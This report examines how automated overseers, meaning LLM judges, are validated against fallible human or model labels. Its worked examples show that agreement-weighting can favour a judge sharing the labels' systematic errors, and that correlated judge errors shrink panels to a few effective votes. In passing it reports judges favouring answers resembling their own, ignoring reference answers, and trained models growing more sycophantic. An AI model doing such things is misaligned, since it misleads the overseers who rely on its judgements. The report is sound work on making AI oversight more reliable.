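# Circularity in calibrating automated overseers against the labels they are meant to check

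## What are automated overseers, and what are they calibrated against?

An automated overseer is an AI system that judges the work of another AI system. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. It receives an answer, or a record of what the other system did, with instructions for judging it, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use overseers because AI systems now produce far more than people can read. They mostly test an overseer by comparing its verdicts with existing ones, typically from humans, and the closer the match, the more they rely on it. But humans make mistakes too, and overseers are partly meant to catch them. When an overseer correctly disagrees with a mistaken human verdict, its measured agreement falls. This matters fairly little if the human mistakes are random, but a great deal if they follow a pattern.

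*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described three formats: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer against a reference solution. The third format exists because judging can be hard even for a model that can do the task. On ten maths questions, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

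Automated overseers were first used to grade answers for benchmarks. They also score outputs during training, where the score serves as the reward and so shapes the model, and they filter candidate answers before a user sees one, as Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. For example, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Meta model using judging instructions that either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with instructions that stressed these values wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

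The remaining job is flagging bad behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released a tool called Bloom that uses a judge model to read transcripts and score each one from 0 to 10 for the presence of a behaviour such as sabotage. A score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence.

### Where the reference labels come from

In this report, an item's reference label is the recorded verdict on it, and its true label is the correct verdict. The two may differ, and only the reference label is on file.

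Some reference labels come from crowd workers paid to pick the more helpful of two answers, or from ordinary users voting on a public website. Others come from experts. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged 159 responses criterion by criterion, and their majority vote became the label. When a question has a checkable answer, the label can come from an answer key. Increasingly, labels come from another model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus write 3,298 test messages, each containing a dubious claim, and in the same step classify the claim as invalid, contested or unverifiable. Their automated grader relies on that classification.

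Even experts disagree about the correct label. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) asked two physicians whether a chatbot's response met each of 911 criteria. The two agreed on 75.6% of the criteria before a review group resolved the rest. On about a quarter of the criteria, then, one of the two was wrong, assuming the question had a right answer. The same problem affects an overseer validated against such labels, as *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out.

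### Scoring an overseer

The sycophancy study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, dated October 2026, shows how an overseer is validated in practice. The researchers built an overseer to detect sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction. To test it, three of them separately labelled 299 exchanges without seeing the overseer's output, then discussed their disagreements and finalised their labels. The majority label for each exchange became the reference label. The confusion matrix below counts each combination of overseer verdict and reference label.

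| | Human majority: sycophantic | Human majority: not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer: sycophantic | 131 | 24 |
| Overseer: not sycophantic | 0 | 144 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the overseer's verdict matches the label, here 275 of 299 (92.0%). Sensitivity is the same share among items labeled "yes", 131 of 131 (100%), and specificity is the same share among items labeled "no", 144 of 168 (85.7%).

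Accuracy can be misleading when bad items are rare. If only 5% of items are bad, an overseer that never flags anything is 95% accurate but catches none of them. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, therefore track sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect overseer and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. They report that Meta had run a panel of judges in production for over a year, and every component metric looked acceptable. In its first audit against independently reviewed human labels, the panel scored −0.022 on this measure at detecting failures of the AI agent's own capability. Repeated revisions raised the score to 0.550.

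All of these figures, though, measure agreement with people. In all 24 disagreements in the table, the overseer flagged an exchange that the humans passed. The overseer may be too strict, or the humans may have missed some sycophancy, and the table fits both explanations equally well. The humans were divided more often on these items than on the others, which hints at borderline cases, but they were unanimous on 18 of the 24. The 275 matches may also include errors, because the table counts an item as a success even when the overseer and the humans made the same mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the human majority "a practical comparison reference rather than infallible ground truth".

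### Three uses of the labels

Labels can do three different things for an overseer, and people who talk about "calibrating" one often run them together.

One way to calibrate overseers against human labels is to choose among them, or weight them, by how well they agree with those labels. Anthropic hand-labelled 40 transcripts and tried 11 models as judges for Bloom. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the transcripts most like the humans had, with a rank correlation of 0.86 against 0.75 for the runner-up, and Anthropic used it as the evaluator for its published results. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of how models reason about groups of people, chose GPT-5 as its main judge on the same grounds. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.76 on 100 expert-scored responses, against 0.71 for the next model, though 100 responses are hardly enough to establish that gap. Choosing a single overseer is the extreme case of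 weighting, because that overseer gets all the influence. A milder version, agreement weighting, gives each overseer influence according to how often it matches the labels.

Another use is correcting the scores. Suppose a fraction π of items are truly bad. An overseer flags some of those and also some good ones, so Luo and Gao write the flagged fraction y, on average, as

y = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π

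Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve this equation for π. If the sycophancy overseer flags 30% of a new batch, its false-alarm rate of 14.3% gives a corrected figure of (0.300 − 0.143) / 0.857, or about 18%. The correction assumes that the error rates carry over to the new batch. It is also noisy for weak overseers, because their denominator is smaller and halving it quadruples the variance of the estimate. When the sensitivity and specificity come from human labels, the corrected figure estimates how often *the human majority* would have said yes.

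The last use is to tell readers how good the overseer is. Zheng and colleagues defended the whole approach by showing that GPT-4 matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. The clinical-reasoning benchmark turned this comparison into a pass mark. Its grader was acceptable if its agreement score was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its confidence interval included their average.

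The effect of a bad label depends on how the labels are used. When they are used for reporting, a bad label distorts a number that readers see but leaves the overseer's verdicts unchanged. When they are used for correction, it shifts an estimated rate. When they are used to choose and weight overseers, it changes which overseer decides every later item, including items nobody will ever label.

### Random and systematic error

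How much damage an error does depends on its kind. The JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international bodies that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of an error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is the part that varies unpredictably. Repetition averages out random error but does not reduce systematic error, as the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error* explains for dietary surveys.

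A slip of the mouse is a random label error. The next annotator probably won't repeat it, so a majority vote removes most such slips. A label error is systematic when it recurs on a recognisable kind of item. More annotators of the same sort would repeat it, and an overseer could learn it or share it.

Hisada and colleagues show both kinds of error. They took medical grading criteria written mostly with other countries in mind and had an automated grader apply two Japanese versions of them to the same answers. One version was machine-translated, and physicians had adapted the other to Japan. Re-running the grader with nothing altered changed 7.3% of verdicts, which is random error. Switching versions changed 17.7% of the verdicts on modified criteria. Much of that difference comes from rules that don't fit Japan, such as blood-pressure stages taken from American guidelines when Japanese doctors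 use their own. Under the translated version, an answer that is right for Japan can lose credit every time it is graded.

### Combining several overseers

Individual overseers can be biased. Zheng and colleagues found that some judges favoured the first answer or the longer one. If overseers have different biases, a vote among them should cancel some of the errors, and there is some evidence that it does. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved the consistency of judgments by up to 15%, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters more closely than one large judge did.

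If three overseers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. More exactly, the errors must be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true label is known, one overseer's error gives no information about another's. The definition assumes a known true label because two good overseers will agree most of the time simply by both being right, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are related. Two conditionally independent overseers, each wrong on 10% of items whichever answer is correct, are both wrong on 1% of items. Any excess over that 1% is shared error. In the extreme case, both are wrong on the same 10% of items, and the second overseer adds nothing.

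Not all overseers deserve an equal vote, and under ideal conditions the right weights have a formula. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. It needs three assumptions:

- The overseers are conditionally independent.
- Each has symmetric errors, meaning the same accuracy p on items whose true label is "yes" as on items whose true label is "no".
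- The two true labels are equally common.

The derivation is short. Before any votes, the odds of "yes" are even. A "yes" vote from an overseer of accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely when "yes" is correct as when "no" is, so it multiplies the odds by that ratio, and a "no" vote divides them by it. Independence is what permits multiplying the ratios for all the overseers together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each overseer adds or subtracts the weight

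w = log(p/(1 − p))

and the panel answers "yes" when the total is positive. Since this always picks the more probable answer, no other rule makes fewer errors on average.

With natural logarithms, an overseer with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, one with 70% gets 0.85, and one with 50% gets zero. So one overseer at 90% outvotes two at 70%, but not three. The weights rise steeply near the top, where an overseer at 99% gets 4.60, more than twice the weight of one at 90%. The weighted vote also becomes much more accurate as the panel grows. By Berend and Kontorovich's bound, the vote of twenty independent overseers at 80% is wrong on at most 1.6% of items.

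Two of the three assumptions are easy to relax. If "yes" items are rarer than "no" items, adding a constant to the total corrects for this. If errors are asymmetric, "yes" and "no" votes can have separate weights, but these are unreliable when estimated from small samples. The sycophancy overseer missed none of 131 positives, so calculating the weight directly from that record would make its "no" infinitely strong, overriding any number of other overseers. For symmetric overseers with short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight p − ½, which stays finite but cannot make full use of one outstanding expert. The third assumption, independence, has no comparable fix, and they call it the only truly restrictive assumption.

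*Towards Group Learning* (2022) states that the formula is optimal when p is the overseer's real competence. Real competence means accuracy against the true label. When p is unknown, Berend and Kontorovich estimate it by testing each expert m times and counting the k correct answers, which requires knowing the correct answers. Nobody knows them for overseers. The JCGM describes a true value as "in practice, unknowable". Developers have reference labels instead, so they use the rate of agreement with those labels as p. An overseer that repeats the labels' errors therefore gains weight as if it had been right.

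## Why does weighting overseers by agreement reward the labels' errors?

How often an overseer agrees with the labels depends on its own error rate, on the labels' error rate, and on how far the two sets of errors overlap. For yes-or-no items the relation is exact. Let e be the share of items the overseer gets wrong, r the share with a wrong reference label, and b the share on which both are wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong verdicts are the same verdict, so overseer and label agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. At least one of them is wrong on e + r − b of the items (e + r counts the shared errors twice), which leaves 1 − e − r + b on which both are right. Adding the b on which both are wrong gives

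agreement = 1 − e − r + 2b

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive this for any two classifiers. Here the labels take the place of one of them.

A perfect overseer (e = 0, b = 0) scores 1 − r because it disagrees with every wrong label. Compared with a perfect overseer, any other overseer has one fewer match for each error it makes on a correctly labelled item and one more for each label error it repeats.

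### When the label errors are random

If the overseer's errors have nothing to do with the labels' errors, b is just the product er, and the formula becomes

agreement = 1 − r − (1 − 2r)e

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a more accurate overseer still agrees with them more often. If r is the fraction of wrong labels, the gap in agreement between two overseers is 1 − 2r times their gap in accuracy, so with 10% of labels wrong, a ten-point gap in accuracy becomes an eight-point gap in agreement. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove the same result in *Don't Label Twice* and conclude that anyone who wants to find the better of two classifiers on a fixed budget should collect one noisy label for each of many items rather than several for each of a few.

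The product rule needs slightly more than conditional independence. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) points out in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* that it generally fails when error rates differ between "yes" and "no" items. This can be enough to change a ranking. Suppose half the items are truly "yes", and the labellers miss 20% of those but never err on a "no". An overseer that misses 10% of the "yes" items and makes no other errors is 95% accurate and agrees with 87% of the labels. Another that errs only on 8% of the "no" items is 96% accurate but agrees with 86%. The less accurate overseer ranks higher because it errs in the same direction as the labellers, even though it doesn't copy their mistakes on particular items.

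### The running example

Copying the labels' errors does far more damage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items are mislabelled, all of one recognisable kind, such as medical answers that are right for Japan but wrong under American guidelines. A type A overseer errs on 5% of items, independently of everything else. A type B overseer shares the labellers' misconception, so it errs on all 100 mislabelled items, as well as on 2% of the other 900.

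| | Right on the 100 mislabelled items | Right on the other 900 | Accuracy | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 95 | 855 | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Type B | 0 | 882 | 88.2% | 98.2% |

For A, b is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the formula gives an agreement rate of 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.86. For B, b is the full 0.10, so the rate is 1 − 0.118 − 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.982. B agrees with the labels 12.2 points more often than A, even though it makes more than twice as many errors. A perfect overseer would agree with the labels 90.0% of the time, which is also less often than B.

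Medicine has had this problem for decades, because researchers often have to assess a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) uses the profession's term for the resulting distortion, "gold standard bias", and cites Valenstein's 1990 finding that the new test appears more sensitive and more specific than it is when the two tests' errors are highly correlated.

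Using the agreement rates as accuracies in the log-odds formula gives A a weight of log(0.86/0.14) = 1.82 and B a weight of log(0.982/0.018) = 4.00. One B then outvotes two As, whose weights add up to 3.63 before rounding. B would also outvote a perfect overseer, whose 90.0% agreement gives it a weight of 2.20. Their true accuracies would have given A a weight of 2.94 and B a weight of 2.01.

In a panel of two As and one B, agreement weights let B decide every item, so the panel makes B's 118 errors. The labels contain only 100 errors, so the panel is less accurate than the labels it was meant to check. With equal votes, the panel gets a mislabelled item right whenever both As do, which leaves about 10 errors on the 100 mislabelled items. On the other 900, the panel errs only when at least two of the three overseers do, which happens about 4 times. Weights based on true accuracy would give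 the same verdicts as equal votes, since the two As would outvote B when they agreed and B would decide when they didn't.

| Two As and one B | Errors | Labels matched | Labels disputed | Disputed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement weights | 118 | 98.2% | 18 | 0 |
| Equal votes | about 14 | 90.6% | about 94 | about 90 |

A developer who compares the two panels by their agreement with the labels will choose the one with eight times as many errors.

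The example is extreme in having B copy every label error, but B would rank above A with much less copying. If B repeated only 40 of the 100 errors, it would be 94.2% accurate, slightly less than A, and would still agree with the labels more often than A does (92.2% of the time). A single B has to repeat at least 93 of the errors to outvote two As. Larger groups need less copying, because the formula counts each B as independent evidence. Two Bs outvote three As once each repeats the same 57 label errors.

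The result also depends on the weighting rule. Picking only the overseer that best matches the labels lets B decide every case. Comparisons of candidate judges often rely on this kind of agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) assessed 54 models by their agreement with human annotators, and acknowledges that the annotators' judgments may reflect the perspectives of a North American pool. Weights directly proportional to agreement favor B less than log-odds weights do. They would give each A 0.86 and B 0.98, so two As would still outvote B.

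That protection disappears if the weights vary from item to item. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that predicts how reliable each judge will be on each item, keeps the judges with the highest scores, and weights them in proportion to those scores. If such a predictor had learned reliability from the faulty labels, it would score B far above A on the mislabelled kind of item, where A matches the labels 5% of the time and B always does. B would then decide those items, and the two As would decide all the others. The panel would make about 104 errors while matching 99.6% of the labels. The finer weighting raises agreement here by identifying exactly the items on which the labels are wrong.

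### From verdicts to new labels

Developers could try to catch the label errors by having people review every label that the panel disputes. The agreement-weighted panel disputes only the 18 labels on which B makes its own errors, and all 18 are correct. Even a flawless review would therefore find none of the 100 label errors, and its result would look like further evidence that the labels can be trusted. Reviewing a random 18 of the equal-vote panel's 94 disputes would find about 17 errors, and reviewing all 94 would find about 90 of the 100.

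The medical version of this procedure is discrepant analysis, in which a laboratory re-tests only the samples on which the new test and the reference disagree. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) compares it with other ways of coping with an imperfect reference. In the running example, the procedure misses any mistake that B and the labels share, because it reviews only disagreements.

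If the panel's verdicts become the next set of labels, the number of wrong labels rises from 100 to 118. After this one round, A's agreement with the labels falls to 84.4%, while B matches them perfectly because they are its own verdicts. B's log-odds weight therefore becomes infinite, and no number of As can outvote it.

Training on another model's verdicts is already normal practice. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) trained a small overseer on about a million verdicts from a larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, and then measured its accuracy against verdicts from the same model. Eleven people supplied 3,212 annotations and agreed with 97.5% of Nemotron's labels, so errors are probably few when, as here, the overseer has a reference answer to compare with. But if Nemotron consistently misjudges some kind of answer, the small overseer can learn the mistake and the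 test will count it as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related effect when a judge's verdicts replace the answer key. The judge inflates the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it shares with them.

Verdicts can also serve as training rewards. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a common precaution, keeping a training example only when enough judges agree on it. This does nothing against shared errors and can even raise the error rate. If three Bs judge the 1,000 items and developers keep only the unanimous verdicts, they keep all 100 shared errors. The filter removes about 53 items, nearly all of which the majority had judged correctly, so the share of wrong verdicts rises from 10.1% to 10.6%.

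A reward also changes what the trained model produces. Suppose the labellers mistakenly approve a certain kind of bad answer. B approves it too, so training with B as the source of reward makes such answers more common. If their share doubles to 20% of the items, and the labellers go on approving them, B's errors rise to 216 per 1,000 while its agreement rises slightly to 98.4%. A is as accurate as before, but its agreement drops to 77.0% because the error it doesn't share with the labellers has become more common.

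### Would held-out labels reveal the problem?

One objection is that machine learning has a standard defence against this problem. Developers hold back some labelled items, set the weights on the rest, and test the result on the items held back. In cross-validation, they repeat this with different items held back each time until every item has been used for testing.

Two papers give good support for trusting such tests even when the labels are noisy. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that a noisy validation set is reliable under certain conditions. They also used one to improve several image classifiers, including on a clothing dataset with real label errors. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) argues that accuracy on held-out noisy labels reliably predicts accuracy on clean ones, and uses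 it to decide when to stop training.

Held-out data catches memorisation, but it does not catch B's error. An overseer that had memorised 100 random slips in its training labels and erred on 2% of the rest would match 98.2% of those labels but only about 88% of fresh ones, because the slips would fall on different items the next time. B has memorised nothing. It errs on a particular kind of item, which appears in every portion of the data with the same wrong labels. If the 1,000 items are split at random into five portions of 200, each will contain about 20 mislabelled items. B will match about 196 labels in each portion and A about 172, give or take 5 or so, so cross-validation will favour B in all five.

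The proof by Chen and colleagues has two steps, and only one of them holds here. That step goes from the sample to the population. With 1,000 held-out items, an overseer's long-run agreement is, with 99% probability, no more than 4.8 points below the measured figure. The other step goes from agreement to accuracy, and it assumes that once the true label is known, the item's content gives no information about whether the reference label is wrong. In the running example, the content fully determines whether the reference label is wrong. Under their assumption, no classifier could agree with more than 1 − r of the labels in the long run, which is 90.0% here, so B's 98.2% would be impossible.

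Someone who knew that 10% of the labels were wrong could therefore detect a problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction for testing overseers against imperfect human labels, which requires known human error rates and conditional independence. When label errors are equally common on "yes" and "no" items, the correction amounts to solving the random-error formula for e. For A this gives the correct error rate, 5%. For B it gives −10%, an impossible rate that signals a problem. But developers rarely know r, and B's 98.2% agreement looks excellent to anyone who assumes the labels are correct.

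*JudgeProfile* (2026) is a case where high agreement is hard to interpret. It had language models rate answers on many separate attributes and fitted 87 weights to reference labels. Average agreement across 21 judges rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and tests on three datasets showed that useful weights carried over to held-out labels. On one benchmark, several judges reached near-perfect agreement because the paired answers differed clearly in style, which made the labels easy to predict. Those labels may well be right, but the fit would look just as good if style had misled the people who wrote them.

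More labels of the same kind don't correct the weights. Berend and Kontorovich show that with enough test items, weights estimated from experts' track records do almost as well as weights based on their exact competence. But if the track records are based on agreement with faulty labels, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that agreement, not of competence.

Dorner and Hardt identify a condition that rules this failure out. Among the items that only one of two classifiers gets right, the labels must be at least as accurate where the better classifier is right as where the worse one is. In the running example, A alone is right on about 112 items, and the labels are correct on only 17 of them. B alone is right on about 44, and the labels are correct on all 44. When the condition is violated this badly, the chance that a test favours A goes to zero as the test set grows. Dorner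 and Hardt note that a majority vote among several labellers per item can correct the comparison, but that works only if most labellers get each such item right, and here most of them share the mistake. Held-out labels would show that B is worse only if they came from a source without that mistake.

They describe label errors that favour the worse classifier as unusual, and give the example of a classifier trained on part of the test set. Such errors may be more common for overseers, since language models learn from human writing and ratings and can pick up the labellers' misconceptions.

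## How far do overseers share errors with the labels and with one another?

The running example assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong and that type B repeats all of those errors. Audits of real labels have found anything from under 1% to more than a quarter wrong, so 10% is realistic for some datasets and far too high for others. The assumption about type B is harder to check, because most studies of overseers' errors use the labels to decide what counts as an error.

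### How often are the labels wrong?

*Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an AI system for Arabic, cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. The Jais developers audited Arabic benchmarks and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). They removed 0.6% of a test of cultural knowledge and 18.2% of a medical one. For about half of the removed items, at least two of the audit's judges attributed the problem to the reference answer. Other items had faulty questions or answer options.

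*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) also found many likely label errors. Five copies of an AI auditor checked 1,047 medical calculation questions and flagged 279 labels (26.6%). Reviewers agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they checked, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. By contrast, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found about 30 invalid items among the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only about one had a wrong answer key. Nearly all the rest were invalid because of faults in the grading software.

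In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) audited seven benchmarks, four of which test AI judges and reward models (models that score answers during training). They gave the items to 114 models, estimated each model's overall ability, and flagged a label as suspect if stronger models were less likely to match it. They flagged 874 of 19,164 items (about 5%), with rates ranging from under 1% on maths questions to 32% on one set of hard chat questions. GPT-5.4, which checked the results, classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

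Many of these errors follow a pattern. Translating a question into Arabic can change which answer is correct. The labels that the medical auditor flagged often came from misreading patient data or combining the right data wrongly, and some questions had no answer. Land and Bikel traced many errors to mechanical labelling rules. One benchmark paired some terse "good" answers with detailed "bad" ones containing a planted flaw, but sometimes the terseness was worse than the flaw. In another case, the preferred answer claimed that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Other errors came from older datasets that benchmark builders had copied without rechecking.

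Checking the labels doesn't always reveal their errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces some errors in tests of rule-based decisions to a fault shared by the procedure that generated the reference answers and the replay used to check them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an automated audit found 12 defects in a scientific coding benchmark that human reviewers had already approved. The benchmark's creators later confirmed all 12.

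### What do human raters get wrong?

Human preferences are less reliable than most answer keys. Feng and colleagues cite a dataset in which annotators agreed only 66% of the time. They also had people compare the same pairs of answers in both orders, and on hard questions the two verdicts were inconsistent for about a third of the pairs. Some of this variation is random, and more annotators would average it out.

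Systematic errors in the labels are more worrying. Feng and colleagues warn that people miss subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that confirm their own false beliefs. Land and Bikel cite several studies, including *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), as showing that preference labels underweight facts and overweight surface cues. An overseer could easily learn the same biases, though it is less clear how often they decide a label.

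*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the overall error rate in human preferences. It audited the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences, and flagged 450 as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of those to be errors, or 2.2% of the whole set. The true rate could be lower, since models from three providers agreed on only 38 of the errors. It could also be higher, because the flagged pairs were wrong only about 1.7 times as often as random ones, so the audit probably missed many errors.

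### What happens when an overseer is given a wrong reference answer?

Some overseers are given the reference label as an answer to grade against. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with false ones and telling the judges to grade by the reference. A judge that followed instructions would accept answers that matched the false reference and reject the true ones.

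Many judges did not reliably follow the reference answer when it was false. On science questions, randomly chosen false references lowered GPT-4o's score for following the reference from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges mostly rejected answers that matched the false reference, because they relied on their own knowledge instead. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference matched the answer the judge itself would give.

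Lee and colleagues treat this resistance as a failure, which it is in a grader, but an overseer meant to catch bad labels should resist false references. Judges generally followed plausible false references more often than random ones, and real label errors tend to be plausible, so resistance was weakest where it would be most useful. GPT-5 showed almost no resistance, and its score never fell by more than 2.8 points. Given a wrong answer key, such a judge will repeat nearly all of the key's errors, however accurate it is on the subject without the key.

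### Nine judges, two votes

Overseers also share errors with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

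To see how much the judges overlap, write 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right. The correlation between two judges' records, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Averaging k judges who are equally accurate and have an average correlation of φ gives a variance of (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of a single judge. Averaging n independent judges would give 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

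n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The first five judges provided 1.96 of these on average. As the number of judges k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, here about 2.6, so no number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to three independent ones.

The effective number of votes describes variance and doesn't measure how accurate a majority vote will be. Kohli therefore also simulated a panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes, allowing for some items being harder than others. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that 22-point gap. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two similar datasets, the panel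 scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member.

The judges' unanimous answers were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on about 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

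The obvious remedies did little. Rewording the instructions left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, as the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Dawid-Skene, a standard method that estimates accuracies from the votes alone, gave 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority.

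Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models instead of nine on the same three tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also tried a more lenient standard, which compares the panel's split with the human one. If 60 of 100 people choose one label and 40 another, a good panel might be expected to split 60 to 40 too. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people when measured by how closely its votes matched the human split, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by how varied its departures from that split were.

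Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate individual judges do not make the best panel. Starting from the top five or seven, they could always improve both accuracy and variety by replacing at most two members. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd for individual accuracy. Accuracy rose only slightly (0.1 to 1.1 points), and some of that gain may be luck because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items. Variety rose more, by 25% to 56%. Agreement weighting misses such gains because it scores each overseer separately.

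### Do better models make more similar errors?

More accurate models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain seem to overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for whether both models came from the same company.

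Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. The researchers calculated the agreement expected from accuracy alone and measured how much of the remaining room for agreement the models filled:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

They applied this to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy.

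When Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade other models' answers without an answer key, every judge gave higher marks to models whose responses resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

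Newer models share errors even more strongly. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three matched 92% of the labels on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Five small open models matched only 66% of the labels, with an error correlation of 0.20. The correlation between strong and small models was 0.07, so mixing the two kinds gave more independent votes. But a mixed panel of eleven was less accurate than the three strong models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

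### Shared mistakes or shared corrections?

All these studies count any departure from the reference label as an error, whether the reference is an answer key or the majority view of 100 people. If several overseers depart from the label together, they may share a mistake, or they may all be right and the label wrong.

In the running example, using the labels to measure how correlated overseers' errors are can be badly misleading. Nine overseers of type A have independent real errors, but all nine usually reject the same 100 wrong labels, so scoring them against the labels makes their errors look highly correlated. Nine overseers of type B share all 100 label errors, but this scoring counts those errors as correct. If their errors on the other 900 items are independent, they appear to make only independent errors.

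| | φ against the labels | Effective votes | φ against the truth | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of type A | 0.61 | 1.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Nine of type B | 0.00 | 8.9 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The measure gets the two panels exactly the wrong way round.

Random label errors could explain the correlation among the three strong models in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Suppose that 5% of the labels were wrong at random, and that each model independently made real mistakes on 3.4% of the items. The models would then appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56, which is what the researchers observed. A 5% error rate is plausible, because the pairs came from RewardBench 2, and Land and Bikel flagged about a tenth of the items they tested from that benchmark. This doesn't prove that the strong models were right, but it does mean that we can't tell from the correlation whether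 they were.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors and found that flipping 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation. But the ten judges in this test were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few more apparent errors made little difference. When judges are accurate, wrong labels can easily account for most of their apparent errors. The researchers also acknowledge that systematic label errors could distort their estimate.

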